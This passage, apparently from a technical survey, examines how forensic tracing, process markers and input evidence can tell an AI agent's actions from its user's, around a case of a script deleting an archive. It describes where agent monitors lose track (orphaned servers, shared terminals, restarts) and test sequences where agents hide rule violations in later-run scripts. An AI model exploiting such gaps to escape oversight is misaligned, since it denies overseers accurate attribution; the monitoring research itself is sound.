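An investigator can rule out the agent as the cause more firmly than they can establish that it was the cause. If the record is complete and no time-ordered path leads from the agent to the archive, then the agent did not cause the loss through any channel that the collector covers.

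### Dependency explosion

Suppose an agent process reads 40 files and then writes 10. The system calls don't show which files shaped which output, so a cautious trace has to link every write to every read, which gives 400 possible links. Researchers call this *dependency explosion*, and it gets worse at each step back, because each file read may have many possible causes of its own.

If the same work consisted of ten independent parts, each with four reads and one write, there would be only 10 × 4 × 1 = 40 links.

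The order of events already narrows the possible sources of a write a little. An agent that reads four files, writes one, and repeats this ten times can't have based its first write on files it had not yet opened. The first write has 4 possible sources, the second has 8, and so on up to 40 for the tenth, for a total of 220 possible links between reads and writes.

In an example from *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes, and one of the emails led to a malicious download. The trace from the downloaded program led back to the browser, and from there to 225 network connections, only one of which was the source. Lee, Zhang and Xu also traced 100 randomly chosen files from a day's use of a laptop. The average graph had 786 arrows, compared with 67 when they used their own method, BEEP.

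### Splitting a process into units

Lee and colleagues examined 94 long-running programs, including web servers, browsers and text editors. All of them had a main loop that waits for something to happen, deals with it and waits again. BEEP relies on this structure, treating each pass of the loop as an *execution unit* and assuming that an output depends only on inputs from the same unit.

BEEP finds the loops by observing a few training runs of each program, then modifies the program so that every pass through a loop leaves a marker in the system log. Some jobs take more than one unit. In the Apache web server, for instance, one thread puts a request in a queue and another picks it up, so BEEP also marks the memory operations that transfer work between units.

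In one test, an employee opened three secret files and two web pages in the editor vim, then copied text from one of the secret files into a web page. Based on the ordinary log, any of the three files could have leaked through any of 38 connections. BEEP narrowed this down to one file and one connection because it had recorded the memory link between the copying and the pasting. The modifications added less than 1.4% to running time, not counting the audit service that BEEP relies on.

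*ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) kept BEEP's units but recorded far less. It labels each unit with the sources the unit has read, and writes a log entry only when the unit changes a file or sends data. The log grew by about 13 MB a day, less than 1.3% of the size of BEEP's log. Running time rose by less than 7% on servers and less than 5% for ordinary applications.

However, a single pass of a loop can be too small a unit to be useful. In *MPI*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues found that five minutes of browsing in Firefox produced thousands of nodes, because even moving the mouse over a link started a new unit. BEEP could also miss actions that were absent from its training runs. Nobody had used the browser's Back button in those runs, so the trace broke off at a page where the user had clicked it.

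With MPI, a program's developer marks the pieces of data that represent a task, such as a browser tab or an open file. A compiler then inserts markers wherever the program switches between tasks. Across 13 attack cases, MPI produced a quarter as many units as BEEP and ProTracer. In another case, an administrator had accidentally exposed classified files on a file server and wanted to know who had taken which files. BEEP's graph had 962 nodes, while MPI's had 224 when it grouped activity by connection and 78 when it did so by user.

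The grouping by user is the most promising result here for agents, because the graph separated users even though a single server process had acted for all of them. In a code editor with a built-in agent, one process likewise acts for both the agent and Dana. If the editor's developer marked the data that represents an agent's edit, the agent's saves and Dana's would become separate nodes. This requires the source code and some effort, but Firefox needed only 36 annotations in 8 million lines. In *autoMPI*, Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues have since worked on automating the annotation. *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* describes a way to derive units from Windows's built-in event tracing without modifying the programs.

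Nearly all of these figures come from the people who built the systems. An outside team had less success with BEEP-style units, which came with the Linux data in an exercise run by DARPA, the US defense research agency. *SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) reports that the implementation was too immature to give consistent results, so the team discarded the units and worked with whole processes.

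### Following the data itself

Taint tracking attaches a label to each piece of incoming data and copies the label whenever an instruction moves or combines that data, often byte by byte. When the program writes a file, the labels on the written bytes show where those bytes came from, without guesswork about units.

Taint tracking slows programs by a factor of 2 to 10 or more, according to Li and colleagues, which is too much for a machine that someone works on all day. Many taint trackers also miss cases where data influences an output without being copied into it, such as when a program uses a setting to choose between two fixed messages.

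For an agent, a bigger problem than speed may be that the agent program sends its text to a model, usually on someone else's server, and the labels are not sent with it. A tracker on Dana's laptop could give the reply every label that went into the request, but this would restore all the links that taint tracking was supposed to remove. Running the model locally would probably not help much, since a language model's calculations mix the whole input into each word of output.

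### Ranking the paths

Another response to dependency explosion is to keep all the links and search the most likely ones first. SLEUTH labels files, processes and connections by how much the administrator trusts them, and passes the labels along the links. It then searches for the path with the lowest total weight from an alert back to an untrusted source. A link from an untrusted node to a trusted one has weight 0, because an attack would have crossed into the trusted part of the system there. A link between two untrusted nodes has weight 1, and a link from a trusted node has a high weight. The search ends at the first untrusted source it reaches.

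In the DARPA exercise, this reduced 38.5 million events to a graph of 130 events. A simple forward search produced graphs with millions of arrows, and Hossain and colleagues cut that number by a factor of 100 to 500.

In Dana's case, the answer would depend on which addresses the administrator had marked as trusted. SLEUTH's standard rules treat every address outside the organization's network as untrusted. The agent constantly exchanges data with the model provider's outside address, so the agent and everything it wrote would be untrusted too. The path to the agent would then have a low weight and the path to Dana's typing a high one. If the administrator had listed the model provider as trusted, neither path would have a low weight. The ranking therefore largely reflects whether the administrator already trusted the agent, which is reasonable in a search for intruders but circular in a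 dispute over who deleted a file.

NoDoze, another system, ranks events by how rarely they have happened before. That avoids the circularity, but it depends on the cause being unusual. Dana often runs "make release" and her agent often writes scripts, so NoDoze would not rank either path as unusual.

### Language models as investigators

*MINOS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) uses language models to run the backward search. One model plans the next step, such as finding the process that connected to a certain address. A second turns the plan into a database query. Three more assess each event the query returns: a prosecutor argues that it is malicious, a defense attorney argues that it is harmless, and a judge decides. A final model keeps a summary of the attack so far.

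To limit dependency explosion, Minos counts the events a query would return before retrieving them. If there are more than 50, the planner has to narrow the query, for instance to a shorter period. The search ends when the planner concludes that it has found the attacker's entry point, when 20 rounds in a row add nothing, or after 75 rounds.

Wang and colleagues tested Minos on 14 attack scenarios from public datasets. They compared it with NoDoze, DepImpact (which passes scores backward from the alert), and a single GPT-5.2 agent with the same tools. In the table, recall is the share of the attack's true events that a method found, and precision is the share of its output that belonged to the attack. The true graphs had 24 events on average.

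| Method | Recall | Precision | Events in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoDoze | 0.72 | 0.14 | 129 |
| DepImpact | 0.66 | 0.24 | 68 |
| Single agent | 0.40 | 0.15 | 120 |
| Minos | 0.92 | 0.64 | 35 |

Minos took 21 minutes per case on average, while NoDoze and DepImpact took seconds. Minos is still faster than a manual investigation, which takes hours or days. The debate seems worthwhile, since precision fell to 0.51 without it. The choice of model mattered even more. Precision was 0.33 with a weaker model in every role except the query writer, so better models alone may raise the scores.

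These are strong results for finding an attack, and Minos also saves its reasoning for each event so that an investigator can check it. But about a third of the events it returns aren't part of the attack. That is tolerable when an analyst will review 35 events anyway, but much less so when one wrongly included event could shift the blame from a program to a person. The tests also made the task easier for every method by starting each search from an event already known to be part of the attack.

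The larger difficulty is that the judge decides only whether each event is malicious. Nothing in Dana's log is, so a perfect judge would reject every event and return an empty explanation. The same setup could perhaps be used to debate whether the agent or the user was behind each event, but the 14 scenarios don't test that.

### One model turn as a unit

An agent program runs in a loop, and one iteration, from the model request through the tool call's result, looks like a natural execution unit. BEEP's training would probably find this loop, since it is close to the top level of the program and makes system calls on each iteration.

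The units in BEEP are useful because they are mostly independent, but an agent's turns often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent reads a README in turn 2 that says old build output goes in /srv. In turn 9, it writes clean.sh with a deletion pattern that covers /srv. If each turn is a unit, the trace connects clean.sh only to what the agent read in turn 9 and omits the README, which explains the mistake.

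No system event connects the two turns. Model calls are stateless, as Wang and colleagues note, so the agent program keeps the earlier text, called the model's context, in its own memory and resends it whenever the model needs it. The operating system detects data going out over the network in turn 9, but this happens in every other turn too, and nothing about the event singles out the README.

BEEP's memory markers linked copying to pasting in vim, but they would tend to discard the link from turn 2 to turn 9. BEEP deliberately ignores memory that every pass of a loop uses, by excluding any instruction that accesses the same piece of memory in several units. For example, each Apache request adds a line to the log buffer, so tracking that buffer would connect all requests to one another. The agent's context follows much the same pattern, because each turn reads nearly all of it and adds a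 little.

If each turn is treated as depending on all earlier turns, splitting by turn doesn't reduce the number of possible links. Ten turns with four reads and one write each give 220, the same number as using the order of events without splitting. Ignoring the dependence between turns reduces the number but loses real influences.

An investigator can still use turns to identify the initiating actor, because each command the agent runs belongs to a particular turn, and that turn is the step that started the process. Turns are a poor guide to the instructing party, because the request or planted text behind an action may have entered the context many turns earlier. Similarly, Dana may type a command because of something she read an hour ago, and her shell's log will not show it.

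A safer boundary for tracing influence is the point where the context starts empty, typically the start of a new session. Anything carried over from an earlier session on the same machine then has to pass through a file, such as the agent's saved notes or the project itself, and the graph can record that. In Dana's case, the unit would be the whole morning session, and clean.sh would depend on everything the agent had taken in before 09:14:07, including the README and Dana's request. That list may be long, and shortening it using system events alone could remove the real cause.

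## Marking the agent's processes and files

The trace from the missing archive led to both Dana's shell and the agent, but it didn't distinguish the agent from other processes, so an investigator had to recognize it by name. A more direct method is to label the agent's first process at launch with an *agent marker*, which the operating system passes to everything that process starts. Linux already has several inherited labels that could serve as agent markers, and some recent monitors also pass a marker through files.

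A marker can go wrong in two ways. *Under-marking* leaves some of the agent's work unlabeled, and *over-marking* labels work that the person did.

### Labels that processes inherit

The simplest marker is process lineage. A process counts as the agent's if the agent program is among its ancestors. Suppose Dana's agent opens a shell, the shell starts a test server in the background, and the shell then exits. According to the Linux manual page *PR_SET_CHILD_SUBREAPER(2const)*, the kernel makes the server's new parent its nearest living ancestor that is set up to adopt orphaned processes, called a subreaper. If the subreaper is systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, a list of running processes won't distinguish the agent's server from a background job of Dana's. The original parent can be identified only if a collector recorded the server's creation.

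Control groups avoid this problem. Linux uses them to limit and measure the resources used by a set of processes, and a child process starts in its parent's group, according to *CGROUPS(7)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual. If a launcher gives the agent its own group, the test server stays in that group after the shell exits. The kernel can also send a notice when a group becomes empty, from which Dana's investigator would learn whether anything the agent had started was still running that afternoon. However, a program with the right permissions can move a process to another group, so a match shows only that the process was in the agent's group when somebody checked.

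Another candidate is the session ID, which the audit system keeps in addition to the login ID that all four lines of Dana's log share. The kernel documentation page *procfs audit loginuid* describes it as a serial number assigned at each new login. Every process in the session inherits it, so the log can separate two simultaneous logins to one account, as Grubb (2013) explains in *auid?* on the Linux audit mailing list. An agent and its user are similar, except that the agent usually doesn't log in. Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid* (2025) describes the module that records a login, and says to use it only for entry points such as the login screen, SSH (a program for remote logins) and job schedulers. Typing an agent's name in an open terminal is not a login, so the agent gets Dana's session ID.

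Dana could change this by starting the agent over an SSH connection to her own laptop. With the usual login settings, the agent would then have a different session number from her own commands. This requires no new software, but she and the agent would still share an account and all its permissions.

Any of these labels shows that a process came from the agent program or its login. This usually identifies the initiating actor, but if the agent program lets Dana type a shell command at its own prompt, her command inherits the label too. The labels also don't identify the instructing party, because a command the agent runs because of planted text inherits the same labels as one Dana asked for.

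### Containers and the ACE test

A process can leave a control group more easily than it can leave a container's private process numbering, or PID namespace. According to Ubuntu's *pid_namespaces*, a process's PID namespace is fixed when the process is created, and the first process inside the container adopts orphaned processes instead of a subreaper outside it.

King and colleagues relied on this when they recorded ACE (Agent Cross-Layer Evidence), a collection of 4,047 agent sessions for testing attack detectors. They gave each session its own container and its own tracer. All descendants of a container's first process had to stay inside that container, and each tracer kept a separate log, so every event in a session's log came from that session.

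King and colleagues checked for events recorded in the wrong session's log by running ten trials of three simultaneous sessions. Each session ran a script in place of an agent, and the script's commands put a tag unique to that session into their arguments, file names and output. The researchers then searched every log for the other sessions' tags. The logs held 8,240 events from 450 processes, and 720 lines contained the session's own tag while none contained another session's.

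The tags directly cover only about 9% of the events. For the rest, the evidence comes from a second program that read each process's control group 20 times a second. Short commands can start and finish between two readings, but King and colleagues report that every process with an event in the logs matched the right container.

Zero failures in 30 sessions can't alone rule out a leak in almost one session in ten. If each session had an independent chance *p* of a leak, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches 9.5%. If the three sessions in a trial tend to fail together, the better count is ten trials, and the limit rises to 26%. The large number of events adds little evidence, since one faulty container could misplace hundreds of them at once. The scripts also produced only about 275 events per session, less than a tenth of the average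 for a real agent session.

The main reason to trust the method is therefore the argument from how the kernel works. The test is a useful check for obvious mistakes in the setup. A larger limitation for Dana is that the test separated agent sessions from one another, not an agent from its user.

The three settings that King and colleagues leave to future work each lack something the method needs:

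- An agent that somebody starts without a wrapper on a shared machine has no boundary around its descendants.
- A long-running agent service may have started processes before the tracer was attached. A tracer could reconstruct the existing process tree when it starts, but they did not test this.
- An agent inside a code editor or desktop application is part of a program that the user launched, so its processes sit in the user's own tree.

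Dana's agent is unwrapped, which is the easiest kind to fix. King and colleagues note that a small launcher that creates a private numbering before starting the agent would be enough, without a full container.

A person's processes can still end up inside the agent's container. The manual page *pid namespaces* says that processes may enter a numbering below their own but can never move up, so Dana could open a shell inside the container to look at a failed test. A collector that selects events by container would count her commands as the agent's. King and colleagues' tracer would make the opposite mistake and leave her commands out, because her shell doesn't descend from the process it follows. One clue is that the process table inside the container lists the parent of such a shell as 0, because the parent has no number there.

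### A separate account for the agent

If the agent has its own account, ordinary logs separate its actions from the user's without any tracing of process ancestors. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced a standard account for agents and a contained workspace with its own desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an experimental Windows feature that gives each agent its own account and a session separate from the user's. One stated goal is that an agent's actions should be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user".

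As of December 2025, the feature was in preview and off by default, and only an administrator could turn it on. Because of this separation, someone who tries to shut down while an agent is working may get the warning "Someone else is still using this PC", which Microsoft lists as a known issue.

The two accounts still share files. Windows can give an agent read and write access to six of the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads and Desktop. If Dana kept her project in Documents, the agent could write clean.sh there under its own account, and Dana could run it that afternoon under hers. The log would correctly attribute the writing to the agent's account and the deletion to Dana's, but it would not link the two.

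On Linux, a new file belongs to the account that created it, so if the agent has its own account, it would still own clean.sh months later, after any number of restarts. But editing an existing file in place doesn't change its owner, so ownership wouldn't show that the agent had changed one of Dana's scripts.

The table compares these labels on four pieces of work, assuming somebody set up each label before the agent started. The agent adds the nightly job to cron, the machine's ordinary job scheduler.

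| Label | chmod, run by the agent | Test server left running | Nightly job the agent scheduled | rm, run by Dana's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current parent number | Agent | Lost | Lost | Dana |
| Recorded process creation | Agent | Agent | Lost | Dana |
| Separate audit session | Agent | Agent | Lost | Dana |
| Control group | Agent | Agent | Lost | Dana |
| Container | Agent | Agent | Agent, if the scheduler is inside it | Dana |
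| Separate account | Agent | Agent | Agent | Dana |

The separate account works best for scheduled jobs because cron runs a job under the account that owns it. If an agent schedules a job from Dana's account, the job looks like hers. Cron starts it in a new audit session with Dana's login ID, and nothing in the process tree links it to the agent.

Scheduled work is no longer unusual for agents. Li and colleagues compared five agents with operating systems and found scheduled or permanent background work in all five, although in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI it was partial or off by default. Canale and Soulis argue that agents add to an organization's unapproved software by leaving behind scripts and automations, some of which may call a model themselves.

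The last column is the same in every row. All these labels correctly identify Dana as the initiating actor of the deletion, but none indicates that the agent wrote the script. Showing that requires a marker that passes through files.

### Four rules for passing a marker on

Agent-Warden, one of the low-overhead eBPF monitors described earlier, was designed for this purpose. Cui and colleagues start with a mark on the agent's first process and apply four rules:

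1. **Starting a process.** A child inherits its parent's mark, and a process keeps its mark when it switches to running a different program.
2. **Writing.** When a marked process writes to a regular file, the file gets the mark.
3. **Reading.** When an unmarked process reads a marked file, the process gets the mark.
4. **Exiting.** When a marked child process ends, its parent gets the mark.

Let *m*(*x*) be 1 if *x* has the mark and 0 if it doesn't. Whenever *a* influences *b* under one of the rules, the monitor sets

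*m*(*b*) ← *m*(*a*) or *m*(*b*).

The value can change from 0 to 1 but never back. This is the forward tracking described in the previous section, done as events happen and using one bit of memory per process or file. Only successful operations count, so a write that the kernel rejects marks nothing. The mark is attached to the file's inode, the file system's internal record of the file, so it survives renaming.

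The fourth rule passes the mark from a child process to its parent when the child ends, even though the child may not have given the parent any data. Cui and colleagues call this a deliberate overestimate, which keeps short-lived helper processes connected to the rest of the agent's work. The rule also partly makes up for a gap in the monitoring. Scripts often get a command's output through a pipe, a direct channel between two processes, and Agent-Warden doesn't record pipes. Without the rule, it would lose the mark whenever a script called a small program to read a marked file.

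The main experiment followed a mark out of the agent's process tree. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and ran mv to rename it. A second script, which the agent had not started, then ran cat to read the renamed file. The mark passed from the file to cat, then to the second script when cat exited, and then to the script's own log when the script wrote to it. Langfuse, a tool that records what an agent application reports about itself, recorded nothing after the renaming because the second script had no connection to the application.

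Agent-Warden reconstructed this planned scenario in all 120 runs. In another trace, a service on the machine read one of the agent's files tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and the monitor still linked the read to the agent.

These runs show that the mark spreads as the rules specify. Cui and colleagues checked each graph by hand for the expected chain, but they did not count marked processes that were unrelated to the agent, and no person was using the machine. The experiment also contains a mild case of over-marking. Once cat had exited, the second script was permanently marked, and so every later entry in its log would be marked too, including entries about files the agent had never touched.

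### The rules applied to Dana's day

In the morning, the agent writes clean.sh, which gets the mark. It also edits the list of build steps so that one of them runs the script, and the file containing the list gets the mark too.

That afternoon, Dana types "make release". Make gets the mark when it reads the edited list, and passes the mark to the shell that runs clean.sh and then to rm. This lets the monitor connect the agent to the deletion, which the labels on processes could not do. But make also passes the mark to the compiler and everything else it starts, so every file in the finished release gets it.

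The exit rule has a much broader effect, and it applies hours earlier. When Dana closes the agent that morning, a marked process ends whose parent is her own shell. Cui and colleagues describe no exception for the agent's first process, so under the published rule her shell gets the mark at that moment, and everything she runs from that terminal afterward inherits it.

An exception for the agent's first process would only delay this. When Dana ran a build, the shell running clean.sh would exit and mark make, if make did not already have the mark, and make would then exit and mark Dana's shell.

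The mark would persist after the user closes the terminal, because many shells save their command history to a file on exit, and the next shell reads that file when it starts. The mark would pass from the old shell to the history file, and then to the new shell.

The next table shows what an investigator would find at the end of the day under three versions of the method. It assumes that Dana closes the agent and then opens her editor from the terminal where she had run it.

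| Time | Event | Initiating actor | Inheritance only | With reading and writing | With all four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:07 | The agent writes clean.sh | Agent | Marked | Marked | Marked |
| 09:14:09 | chmod makes clean.sh executable | Agent | Marked | Marked | Marked |
| 11:05:10 | Dana's editor writes notes.txt | Dana | – | – | Marked |
| 14:52:33 | rm deletes the archive | Dana | – | Marked | Marked |
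| 15:20:05 | Dana's editor repairs clean.sh | Dana | – | Marked | Marked |

Inheritance alone correctly identifies the initiating actor in all five rows but misses the agent's part in the deletion. The file rules mark the deletion, but they also mark Dana's repair, because her editor has to read the script before she can fix it. With all four rules, every event is marked, so the mark no longer distinguishes between them.

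A narrower exit rule might help. When a child exits, the monitor could mark its parent only if a pipe had connected them, which is how most scripts collect output. This rule would not mark Dana's shell when make exits, because the shell receives only make's exit status, while the text goes to the terminal. The monitor would have to record pipes, which Cui and colleagues list as future work.

The same monitor can also lose important marks. It keeps a file's mark in memory, so a restart erases it, and a shortage of memory can too. If Dana had restarted her laptop at lunch, neither clean.sh nor the list of build steps would have had the mark that afternoon, and the deletion would have looked like hers alone. An investigator could still find the connection by tracing backward through the saved events, which include the morning's write. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks with the files on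 disk, though this would be somewhat slower.

### Services that work for everyone

The effect is worst where one process does work for many others. If the agent schedules a nightly job, it writes a marked file that cron reads. Cron then gets the mark, and so does every job it starts afterward, including backups that Dana set up years ago. Without the reading rule, even the agent's own job would be unmarked, so the marks can't distinguish the agent's job from Dana's backups with or without the rule.

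The test server from earlier causes an even broader error. Systemd adopted the server when it became an orphan, so when the server stops, the exit rule marks systemd instead of the process that started the server. Cui and colleagues mention this as a boundary case for later work. The effects could be large, since systemd starts most of the machine's services, and each service it starts from then on would inherit the mark. The error may also happen often, because agents regularly run servers and other tasks in the background.

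If Dana's customer data had been in a database, the agent could have deleted it by sending a request to the database server. The executing process would then be the server, which descends from systemd and not from the agent. Agent-Warden doesn't follow network connections or the local sockets that programs use to communicate with services, so it would mark neither the server nor the change. A monitor that did follow them would mark the server at the agent's first request, and would then mark everything the server wrote afterward, for anyone.

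Audit IDs have had the same problem with services since long before AI agents. In *auid of a script started by a daemon process*, Grubb (2017) answers an administrator who had started an application from their own login session. The application ran other people's scripts, and the log listed all of that activity under the administrator's login ID. Grubb's solution was to start the service through systemd, which gives it no login ID. The log would then no longer attribute the activity to the administrator, but to identify who requested it, the service itself has to record whose request it is carrying out.

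### Keeping two markers

Much of the trouble comes from using one mark both for what the agent started and for what its data reached. A monitor could keep separate markers for initiation and influence, and pass only the influence marker through files. In Dana's case, rm would have the influence marker but not the initiation marker, which correctly describes a deletion that she set off with a script the agent had written. Her repair would have the same combination, so an investigator would still have to look at the path to tell a harmful contribution from a harmless one.

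*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing system that could keep both. The system, also called ActPlane, enforces rules on agents inside the Linux kernel, such as "run the tests before committing". It passes labels along when a process starts another process, runs a program, reads or writes data, or connects to the network. It can separately check whether a process descends from a particular program. Each process or file can carry up to 64 labels, each stored as a single bit.

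With that much room, a monitor could use a different label for each agent session. Over-marking would then do less harm, because a label on Dana's notes would at least identify one session and a limited set of files. But someone who runs fifty sessions a day would run out of 64 labels on the second day.

A monitor can catch more violations by following an agent's work beyond its own tool calls, as ActPlane's results show. Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real software projects and had a model generate 114 sequences in which an agent broke one of them. The agent broke the rule directly in some sequences, while in others it wrote a script and ran it later or hid the forbidden step inside something that looked harmless. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three systems that check only tool calls or their contents. The difference came mainly from the sequences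 with scripts or hidden steps. ActPlane missed violations largely because a model had translated some rules too narrowly, and one round of corrections raised its detection rate to 95%.

For attribution, these tests have the same weakness as Agent-Warden's: the sequences were short and contained no work by a person. Zheng and colleagues expect labels to accumulate over long sessions, a problem they call over-tainting. To reduce it, whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels, or the agent can start a new subprocess without the inherited ones. Removing a label such as "has read a password file" is reasonable, but a subprocess without the agent marker would look like the user's. Neither remedy was needed in the tests, so it remains unclear how much of a person's work would be labeled after a week of sharing a machine with an agent.

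### Agents without a process of their own

All of this assumes that someone can identify the agent's first process. For a product with a fixed program name, a rule can match the name at launch, as ActPlane's example rules do for Claude Code. But a homemade agent may be a few dozen lines of Python and, like OpenClaw, appear only under its runtime's name. Canale and Soulis built a Windows detector that looks for a process with a connection to a known model service and a shell among its descendants. It detected an intermittently active agent in about one scan in three. A marker applied after detection would miss all of the agent's earlier actions.

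Sharma and Shah point out that an agent's task may continue after its first process has restarted or moved to another machine. Each new process needs the marker and a record that it belongs to the same task.

Agents inside code editors are harder to mark. In Visual Studio Code, according to Canale and Soulis, they run in the extension host, a process that the editor starts for its add-ons. Marking the whole editor would also mark everything Dana types in it. Marking only the shells it opens would miss the agent's file edits and web requests, because tools that run inside the agent's own process don't start a shell. The file rules don't solve this either. Agent-Warden keeps one mark per process, shared by all its threads, so an editor that opens a single file from the agent stays marked until it closes. Separating the agent's actions from Dana's would require annotations inside the editor,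 like MPI's.

Whether the marker reaches a tool outside the agent program depends on where the tool runs. Many agents get extra tools from small servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. If the agent starts such a server on Dana's laptop, the server is a child process and inherits the marker. If the server is on another machine, her laptop records only a connection, and the tool's actions are recorded in somebody else's logs.

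Some coding agents run entirely in the cloud and, as Canale and Soulis note, leave no trace on the laptop. If such an agent had written clean.sh, Dana would have received the script when she downloaded the latest version of the project. The laptop's record would show git, the version-control program, writing the file at her command. No marker on the laptop could identify the agent, although the project's history might list it as the author.

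Process markers can't distinguish a user's commands from an agent's when both share a terminal, even if everything runs on one machine. Suppose Dana and the agent both enter commands in her editor's terminal panel. One shell runs all the commands, so they have the same parent process ID, session ID, control group and account. If the shell has the agent marker, Dana's commands inherit it, and if it doesn't, the agent's commands look like hers. To separate them, an investigator would need to know whether each command was typed at the keyboard or sent by a program.

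## Evidence that a person gave the input

A process without an agent marker may come from a person, a scheduled job, an update program or an agent that nobody marked. To show that Dana typed "make release", an investigator needs a record of the typing, but the audit log from that afternoon begins only afterward, when her shell started make.

### From the keyboard to the shell

Typing the command takes 13 key presses, including Enter. For each one, the keyboard sends a code to the laptop, and a kernel driver turns the code into an input event. The window system passes the event to the window that has focus, here the terminal. The terminal program converts the event to a character and writes it to a pseudo-terminal, the channel that appears as pts0 in Dana's log. The shell reads from the other end and receives only characters, with no information about the keyboard.

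Software can add *synthetic input*, meaning keystrokes or clicks that no physical device produced, at nearly every point on this path. Some operating systems and browsers mark it as synthetic.

| How the input gets in | What a monitor can observe |
|---|---|
| A USB gadget that presents itself as a keyboard | Key events from an ordinary keyboard |
| uinput, a Linux facility for creating virtual devices | Key events from a device that the kernel lists as virtual |
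| XTEST, an extension of the X window system on Linux | Key events from a special test device |
| SendInput, the usual Windows function for simulating input | Key events with an "injected" flag |
| An event that a program posts on macOS | Key events with a field for the sending process's number |
| A script inside a web page | Browser events with the property isTrusted set to false |
| The browser's debugging interface | Browser events with isTrusted set to true, as for a real click |
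| An accessibility request to press a button | The button's response, without a key press or click |
| Text that a program writes directly to the pseudo-terminal | No key events at all |

The last row helps distinguish Dana's command from the agent's in the editor's shared terminal panel, where one shell ran both. If the editor writes the agent's commands directly to the pseudo-terminal, a log of keyboard events would contain 13 key presses for Dana's command and none for the agent's.

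Where a flag exists, it describes only how the input reached the system and doesn't identify who produced it. If Dana worked from home through a remote desktop program, the program might replay her typing on the office machine with SendInput or XTEST, and her keystrokes would look synthetic. On-screen keyboards and dictation software often work the same way. Some key-remapping programs also read the physical keyboard and resend all its input through a virtual one. A rule that attributed all synthetic input to the agent would therefore misattribute text entered with an on-screen keyboard or dictation software by a person who can't use a physical keyboard.

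The opposite error, attributing an agent's input to a person, is just as easy to make. An agent may control a virtual machine from outside through its emulated keyboard, which the operating system inside treats as hardware.

### Input shortly before the action

The earliest systems in this line of research used only the timing of input. Cui, Katz and Tan (2005), in *BINDER*, set out to detect malware on personal computers by looking for network connections that no user had triggered. When a process *P* asks for a connection, BINDER measures up to three delays:

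- *D*<sub>new</sub>, the time since *P*'s parent last received user input or network data before it created *P*
- *D*<sub>old</sub>, the time since *P* itself last received user input or network data
- *D*<sub>prev</sub>, the time since *P* last asked to connect to the same host

The connection counts as normal if at least one of these delays exists and is below its limit, or if the connection is on a list of exceptions. In normal use, the first two delays last seconds and the third lasts minutes. After a restart, malware that runs in the background has none of the three, because it starts without input and receives none. In preliminary tests, BINDER detected real email worms and spyware and raised about one false alarm a week.

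An AI agent would pass this test easily. BINDER counts network data as a trigger because web pages load further files on their own. An agent program receives network data every time the model replies, so any connection it makes in the next few seconds would count as normal. These rules suited malware that avoided its victim's attention, but Dana started her agent herself by typing its name.

In *Not-a-Bot*, Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009) certified the presence of input. Their attester, a 500-line module, runs beneath the operating system and monitors the keyboard and mouse. Before sending a message, an email program requests a certificate. The attester issues one only if somebody used the keyboard or mouse within a set time before the request. Its signature covers the whole message, so nobody can attach the certificate to a different one. A security chip, the Trusted Platform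 Module, releases the signing key only if the computer has started the correct attester, so malware that controls the operating system can't forge a certificate.

A bot can still request a certificate just after the user types or clicks. Gummadi and colleagues call this harvesting, and they limit it by requiring a minimum time between certificates. One second worked well for email. They tested the design on a month of keyboard and mouse traces from 328 volunteers at Intel, combined with records of spam and other attacks. Even if bots timed their requests optimally, the system would have stopped 92% of the spam that got past an ordinary filter, without blocking any legitimate mail.

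A limit on the rate works against spam because a spammer needs to send thousands of messages. In a dispute over one deletion, a single coincidence is enough, and coincidences would be common if Dana kept working while her agent ran. Suppose her key presses and clicks arrive at random, at an average of λ per second, and the monitor accepts any input in the previous Δ seconds. An agent's action then has a chance of

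1 − *e*<sup>−λΔ</sup>

of looking like hers. With one input every two seconds and a window of one second, that is 39%. Real typing comes in bursts, which lowers the figure for the same average, but it would remain far too high to support a finding against either of them.

### Input that matches the action

A closer link requires comparing what the person entered with what the computer did. Gummadi and colleagues considered matching recent keystrokes to the text of each message but gave up on it because people switch windows, paste, delete and overwrite.

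Jang, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Gyrus*, used the text on the screen instead of reconstructing the keystrokes. They point out that a click on a payment button shows that somebody wanted to send money but not how much or to whom, so malware could turn a $2 payment to a friend into $2,000 for a stranger. Gyrus runs the user's whole system inside a virtual machine and draws its own copy of each relevant text box on top, which software inside the virtual machine can't alter. When the user physically clicks "send", Gyrus stores the displayed text and later blocks any outgoing message that doesn't match it.

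Gyrus stopped all the attacks in its tests, which included a spam program and scripts planted in Gmail, Facebook and PayPal pages. The delay between a keystroke and its appearance on the screen averaged 39 milliseconds, which few people would notice. But each application needs its own description of which boxes and buttons matter and how their contents appear in the network traffic.

If an agent drafted an email and Dana sent it, Gyrus would provide unusually good evidence that this exact text was on her screen and that a physical click sent it. The record would not show who wrote the text, because Gyrus treats words on the screen as the user's own if the user leaves them there.

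The method would not help with the archive. Jang and colleagues exclude cases where the user does not clearly understand what an action will send, such as the many requests that follow from opening a web page. "Make release" is an extreme example of such a case, because the two words on the screen had no visible connection to customer data.

All of this fails if malware can forge keystrokes. In *Data-Provenance Verification For Secure Hosts*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2012) define data-provenance integrity as the property that nobody can fake or tamper with the source of a piece of data. They apply a cryptographic check of this property at the keyboard, where it is meant to expose key events that malware has made up, and on the network, where a monitor examines outgoing traffic for connections that did not come from a legitimate source. On Dana's laptop, the keyboard check would remove the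 doubt about synthetic input, provided that she typed on a keyboard it covered.

### Linking clicks to system events

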